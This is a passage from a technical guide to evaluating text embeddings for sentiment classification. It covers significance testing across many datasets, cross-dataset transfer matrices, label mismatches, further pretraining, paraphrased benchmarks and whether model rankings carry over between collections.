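| Static RoBERTa | 15.9 | 2.5 |
| w2v-Edin | 6.9 | 6.7 |

The 71 sarcasm tweets alone are enough to put w2v-Edin far ahead. Ordinary ranks limit how much one bad dataset can affect the result, and the weights remove that limit. To account for magnitudes, an evaluator would do better to report the median gap for each pair or use the Bayesian test.

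### Counting the datasets on which a model wins

To find out how many datasets one model beats another on, and which ones, researchers often test each dataset separately and count those with p below 0.05. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, show why this count is unreliable. If the models don't really differ on any of 100 independent datasets, the expected number of false wins is five, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.994.

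Their alternative, the partial conjunction test, comes from medical statistics and genomics. It tests whether the model is better on at least u of the N datasets. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the u-th by N − u + 1. The largest u for which this product and all the earlier ones are at most 0.05 is the minimum number of datasets on which the test supports calling the model better.

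Dror and colleagues applied this to two methods for classifying the sentiment of Amazon reviews, AE-SCL-SR and MSDA. Each method learned from reviews of one kind of product, such as books, and classified reviews of another, such as kitchen appliances. Four kinds of product gave 12 combinations. AE-SCL-SR had the higher accuracy on 11 of them, and the difference was significant on ten when each was tested separately. Here are some of the steps in the partial conjunction test:

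| u | u-th smallest p-value | Multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000019 | 12 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 11 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 8 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.0038 | 7 | 0.027 |
| 7 | 0.0119 | 6 | 0.071 |

The seventh product is above 0.05, so we can say with 95% confidence that AE-SCL-SR is better on at least six of the 12. The Holm correction identifies which six. At the 1% level, the count falls to two. In a comparison of word2vec and GloVe on 12 sets of word pairs, the method also reduced the number of wins from eight to six.

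A more powerful version combines p-values by Fisher's method and would support all ten of AE-SCL-SR's wins. But it requires independent datasets, and the 12 combinations reuse the same four sets of reviews. In a simulation with 100 datasets, some of them correlated, and no real differences, Fisher's method produced a false claim 23% of the time, while the Bonferroni version did so less than 5% of the time.

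Counting wins in this way is useful to a reader whose texts resemble one of the datasets. It requires a p-value for each dataset, which has to be computed from the individual predictions. The results apply only to the datasets compared.

### What the tests assume

Tests that treat datasets as the sample assume the datasets are independent draws from the population the claim is about. Real collections rarely meet this condition, so the p-values are usually too small.

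Overlap is the simplest way that datasets can fail to be independent. If one embedding beats another on 9 of 11 datasets, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.065. If every dataset were listed twice under different names, the embedding would win on 18 of 22 and the p-value would fall to 0.004, even though there would be no new evidence.

Datasets that share a source but no texts cause a milder version of the problem. Five of the 22 tweet datasets come from SemEval, and static RoBERTa beats w2v-Edin on all five. Counting SemEval as a single dataset leaves 14 wins out of 18, and the sign test p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.03. The true p-value is probably in between, because the five datasets differ in year and topic. Corrections such as Holm do not fix this, because they remain valid when the comparisons depend on one another but not when the individual p-values are wrong.

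Hand-picking datasets does more damage, because readers can't detect it from the scores. Suppose two embeddings each win 22 of 44 datasets. An author who reports only 18 of one embedding's wins and four of its losses gets a p-value of 0.004 for a difference that doesn't exist. A p-value from a benchmark that someone else fixed in advance is therefore stronger evidence than the same p-value from datasets the author chose.

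## Checking that the result carries over to new data

Static RoBERTa ranked first with the SVM when the classifier was refitted on each dataset, so that ranking is useful to someone who will label their own tweets and train a classifier on them. Someone who wants to run an existing classifier on tweets from a new source needs a test of how well a classifier trained on one dataset works on another.

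A classifier can fail on a new source because it learns whatever separates the labels in its training set. Suppose that most complaints in a set of phone tweets are about batteries and most praise is about cameras. A classifier can then do well by treating any mention of a battery as negative. This shortcut raises cross-validation scores, because the test folds follow the same pattern, but it is useless for tweets about films. An embedding that captures topics in fine detail makes the shortcut easier to learn.

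### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A transfer matrix records how a classifier trained on each dataset does on all the others. To build one for an embedding:

1. Extract the vectors for all the datasets in the same way.
2. Train a classifier on one dataset, using only that dataset to choose the settings.
3. Score it on every other dataset without changing its weights.
4. Repeat for each training dataset, and fill the diagonal with ordinary cross-validated scores.

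With 22 datasets, this means training 22 classifiers and computing 22 × 21 = 462 transfer scores, which is quick with frozen features. The small example below uses invented accuracies. Each cell lists embedding A's accuracy first, then embedding B's.

| Trained on | Tested on phones (%) | Tested on films (%) | Tested on politics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 90 / 87 | 70 / 80 | 55 / 68 |
| Films | 72 / 81 | 88 / 86 | 58 / 70 |
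| Politics | 60 / 73 | 62 / 75 | 84 / 82 |

The diagonal cells show the refitted evaluation, where A scores higher on all three datasets, averaging 87.3% against B's 85.0%. B scores higher in the other six cells, averaging 74.5% against A's 62.8%. If a paper reported only the diagonal, all its readers would be led to choose A, including those with no labels of their own.

Researchers have tested sentiment classifiers this way for almost twenty years. *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Classifiers carried over better between electronics and kitchen appliances than between books and kitchen appliances. The 12 combinations that Dror and colleagues analysed come from the same four kinds of review.

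Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that many later tests were too easy because the training and test data were too alike. In their benchmark, BOSS, sentiment classifiers are trained on Amazon reviews and tested on other sources, including tweets and sentences from film reviews. Across the benchmark's five tasks, fine-tuned models did better on data like their training set, while large language models given only a prompt with a few examples did better on the other sources. Both kinds of model have improved since 2023, so the sizes of these differences are probably out of date.

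Bommarito (2026), in *SHELF*, gives a recent matrix for a different task, which is sorting texts into 21 subject classes from the Library of Congress. One collection, also called SHELF, consists of 62,899 documents that 25 language models wrote to order. The others are 3,016 passages from books in Project Gutenberg and 4,924 library catalogue records from a benchmark called LCSHBench. The classifier was logistic regression on TF-IDF, and the scores are macro-F1:

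| Trained on | Tested on SHELF | Tested on Gutenberg | Tested on LCSHBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Gutenberg | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| LCSHBench | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

Scores are best compared within a column, where the test texts are the same. On Gutenberg, the SHELF classifier scores 0.32 and a classifier trained on Gutenberg scores 0.51, so training on a different collection lowers the score by 0.19. The SHELF classifier scores 0.88 on its own collection, 0.56 higher than on Gutenberg. The rest of that gap arises because the Gutenberg passages are harder to classify.

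The amount of training data also affects how well a classifier does on new data. When Bommarito cut all three collections to 3,016 documents, the SHELF classifier's score on Gutenberg fell from 0.32 to 0.23. In a matrix of the 22 tweet datasets, the irony dataset would probably look like a poor source of training data simply because it has only 65 tweets. Anyone comparing sources should train on the same number of texts from each.

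Word counts also make transfer hard, because a weight learned for "automobile" doesn't help with a text that uses "car" instead. Embeddings give the two words similar vectors, so they may transfer better, but Bommarito did not build a matrix for any embeddings.

### Leaving one dataset out

Few people with 21 labelled datasets would train on only one of them. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation comes closer to what they would do. For each dataset in turn:

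1. Set the target dataset aside, along with any others from the same series. If the target is SemEval-2013, all five SemEval datasets go.
2. Delete any remaining tweets that also appear in the target.
3. Choose the classifier's settings by leaving out one of the training datasets at a time. The target's labels play no part in this.
4. Train on all the remaining datasets and score the target once.

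Each embedding's 22 scores can then be combined into a mean or an average rank, as before. The scores are not fully independent, because any two of the training sets would share 20 of their 21 datasets even without step 1. The significance tests described earlier would therefore make differences between embeddings look somewhat more significant than they are.

The evaluator also has to decide how much weight to give each training dataset. Weighting all tweets equally or all datasets equally causes the same problems here as when combining scores, so a cap of perhaps 1,000 tweets per dataset is a reasonable compromise.

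### Poor transfer that is really a mismatch in labels

A low transfer score does not always mean that the embedding failed. One common cause is a difference in class balance. The film tweets are 82% positive and SemEval-Fig is 15% positive, so a classifier trained on the film tweets will expect far too many positive ones. If positive tweets look alike in both datasets, and negative ones do too, logistic regression needs only a new constant. With π as the share of positive tweets,

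new z = old z − ln(π/(1 − π)) for the source + ln(π/(1 − π)) for the target

In this case, z falls by 1.52 + 1.73 = 3.25. A tweet with a z of 1 goes from a 73% probability of being positive to 10%, even though the embedding and all the other weights stay the same. Giving both classes equal importance in training reduces the problem, and so does reporting AUC, which depends only on how the classifier orders the texts.

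The datasets may also use different sets of labels. A classifier that can only output "positive" or "negative" gets every neutral tweet wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 57% on the 2013 SemEval test set, where 43% of the tweets are neutral or objective. Removing these tweets makes the comparison fair.

Differences in labelling rules are harder to spot. Suppose two datasets have the same two labels, but their rules disagree on 20% of texts, such as angry tweets that defend a politician. A classifier that follows the first dataset's rules with 90% accuracy on both sets of texts would score about 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% on the second, assuming its mistakes are unrelated to the disagreements. The 16-point drop looks like poor transfer, but it comes entirely from the difference in rules.

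When Augustyniak and colleagues cross-checked their sentiment datasets, they found identical texts with different labels and settled each conflict by majority vote. This works only for exact duplicates. They could not reconcile the datasets' guidelines, and they warn that texts with similar meanings may still have conflicting labels. Librarians also disagree about labels. Bommarito cites a study of 465,187 works in which different catalogues shared a subject heading for 93.3% of works but assigned identical sets of headings to only 39.4%. Some of the losses in the transfer matrix may therefore come from cataloguing habits.

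To measure the effect of the labeling rules, an evaluator can have people relabel a few hundred target texts under the source dataset's guidelines, then score the same predictions against both sets of labels. If accuracy rises from 74% to 90% with the new labels, the rules caused the drop. If it barely changes, the classifier performs poorly on the texts themselves.

### Further pretraining on other datasets

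The tweet study has a leave-one-dataset-out condition that is easy to mistake for a test of transfer. The researchers repeated their further training of BERT, RoBERTa and BERTweet, this time on tweets from the sentiment datasets without their labels. For each target dataset, they tried three sources of text:

- The target's own training folds.
- The other 21 datasets.
- The target's training folds and the other 21 datasets together.

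They then froze the model and cross-validated a classifier on the target dataset's own labels. This is still refitted evaluation, because each classifier was trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset. The experiment therefore measures whether unlabelled tweets from elsewhere improve the features.

These are the average ranks of the three sources for each model, using the SVM's accuracy. The critical difference is 0.71.

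| Model | Target only | Other 21 | All 22 | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | None |
| RoBERTa | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | All 22 better than target only |
| BERTweet | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 | All 22 and other 21 both better than target only |

For RoBERTa and BERTweet, using all 22 datasets was significantly better than using the target alone. For BERT, using the target alone was better by 0.68, which just misses significance. The study does not explain why BERT differed.

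The researchers noticed that training on the other 21 datasets alone tended to work best for small target datasets, while larger ones gained from including their own tweets. The evidence for small targets is weak. On the irony dataset, BERTweet reached 83.1% accuracy after training on the other 21 datasets and 74.6% after training on all 22. This difference is probably due to chance, because the training sets differ by fewer than 60 tweets out of about 48,000, and the higher score reflects only five or six more tweets classified correctly.

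Training BERTweet on tweets from sentiment datasets was not much better than training it on general tweets, either. The researchers paired four versions of BERTweet with each of the five classifiers and ranked the 20 combinations. The version trained on the other 21 datasets had an average rank of 9.8, compared with 10.2 for the version trained on 5,000 general tweets. Someone without access to other sentiment datasets would therefore lose little by using general tweets.

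### Rewording the test texts

New labelled datasets are expensive, so some researchers keep the labels of old ones and have a language model rewrite the texts. This also gives some protection against inflated scores from models that have trained on the published texts.

In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) paraphrased benchmark datasets with Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter language model, using six random seeds. They tested five embedding models on nine English datasets of sentence pairs, where the task is to match human ratings of similarity. All five models' average scores fell by 1.7 to 5.1 points on the paraphrases. Their overall ranking stayed the same, but the ranking on some individual datasets changed. On STS12, for example, Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell from 81.4 to 67.2 and from first place to third.

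A drop like this could also mean that the paraphrases had changed the meaning. To check, Frank and Afli first asked three language models to rate sentence pairs that people had already rated. Gemma's ratings were closest to the human ones, with an average correlation of 0.83. Gemma then rated how similar its own paraphrases were to the originals, giving them an average of 4.26 out of 5. Since a model may overrate its own output, Frank and Afli repeated the ratings with three other models, whose averages ranged from 4.22 to 4.68. Such ratings are less reliable for long texts. For sentences of 20 words or more, the first three models' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.64 with the human ratings.

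*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, from the same two researchers, extends the method to eight kinds of rewriting. The table breaks down the changes in the models' order by type:

| Type of rewriting | Tau, English | Pairs reversed (%) | Tau, multilingual | Pairs reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and style | 0.742 | 13 | 0.816 | 9 |
| Length | 0.619 | 19 | 0.637 | 18 |
| Language | 0.373 | 31 | 0.658 | 17 |
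| All | 0.555 | 22 | 0.761 | 12 |

The low overall figure for English is due in large part to translation, because several of the models were built only for English and rank lower when the texts are translated. The benchmark's developers recommend that anyone who will process only English ignore the language row. When all the rewritten versions were counted, NV-Embed-v2 fell from first to fourth in the English ranking, and F2LLM-v2-4B moved into first.

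HTEB relies more on people to check the rewriting. Three annotators rated 100 examples of each kind of rewriting for quality and fluency, giving 4,800 ratings. Every kind passed the required average of 3 out of 5, and the overall averages were 4.09 for quality and 4.42 for fluency. For most kinds, the embeddings moved almost as far when annotators rated the new text highly as when they did not, so poor rewriting does not seem to explain most of the effect.

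A rewritten text can be fluent and faithful but still need a different label, so people also compared 140 rewritten sentence pairs with the originals. Depending on the kind of rewriting, 88% to 96% of their similarity ratings stayed within one point on a scale from 0 to 5. This is reassuring for similarity tasks, but it doesn't show whether sentiment labels still apply. A language model might wrongly rewrite "This phone is sick" as "This phone doesn't work", making the label "positive" wrong. If it wrote "This phone is excellent", the label would still be right, but the slang that made the tweet difficult would be gone. Anyone rewording a tweet dataset should have people label a sample of the new versions without seeing the originals, and check that the new versions still read like tweets.

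Rewording a dataset's texts can reveal that a model depends on particular wording. But even perfect rewording keeps the original topics, class balance and labelling rules, so it doesn't replace a test on data from a new source.

### Whether the order of models carries over

Bommarito also compared embedding models on the three library collections. He trained a new logistic regression on each model's frozen features within each collection, then measured how well the rankings of 24 models agreed:

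| Collections compared | Spearman correlation | 95% interval | Pairs reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF and Gutenberg | 0.87 | 0.61 to 0.98 | 12 |
| SHELF and LCSHBench | 0.77 | 0.43 to 0.96 | 18 |
| Gutenberg and LCSHBench | 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.99 | 8 |

Embeddings rank very similarly on the two human-written collections, although a TF-IDF classifier trained on Gutenberg scored only 0.21 on LCSHBench. A good choice of embedding can therefore carry over between sources even when a trained classifier does not. Someone could then choose an embedding model from published results but would still need local labels to train the classifier.

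The model rankings also stayed nearly the same when the documents became harder to classify. SHELF's documents often contain the name of their own subject class, which makes them easier to classify. Deleting these names and related label words lowered the average score by 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 on Gutenberg, but the model rankings before and after had a correlation of about 0.99 on both.

Before testing search, grouping and pair comparison, Bommarito wrote down that agreement would require a correlation of at least 0.6, with an interval entirely above zero. All three tasks met this standard against both of the other collections, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.95. The three results are not independent confirmations, because the tasks reuse the same documents and labels.

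Some of the agreement comes from including weak models, which rank near the bottom everywhere. Without RoBERTa and two small models trained on dictionary text, the lowest correlation in classification fell from 0.77 to 0.66, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93. The study also does little to help choose among the best models. The top twelve configurations on SHELF's subject task are within 4.6 points of one another. The largest current models are also missing, since none of those tested has more than 596 million parameters.

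For sentiment, the private dataset of Augustyniak and colleagues allows a similar comparison with older models, using classifiers trained on the public datasets. The order of the models mostly carried over to the private texts, but less reliably after fine-tuning. With frozen features, the ranking of eleven models by average public score has a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on the private texts. For the eight models the researchers fine-tuned, the correlation is 0.69.

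With frozen features, nine of the eleven models scored higher on the private texts than their public average. But the private texts are all in Polish or English, while the public average includes languages with much less training data, such as Latvian, so the classifiers may still have lost performance by moving to a new source. To measure any loss, the researchers would have needed to train another classifier on the private labels and compare the two on the same texts.
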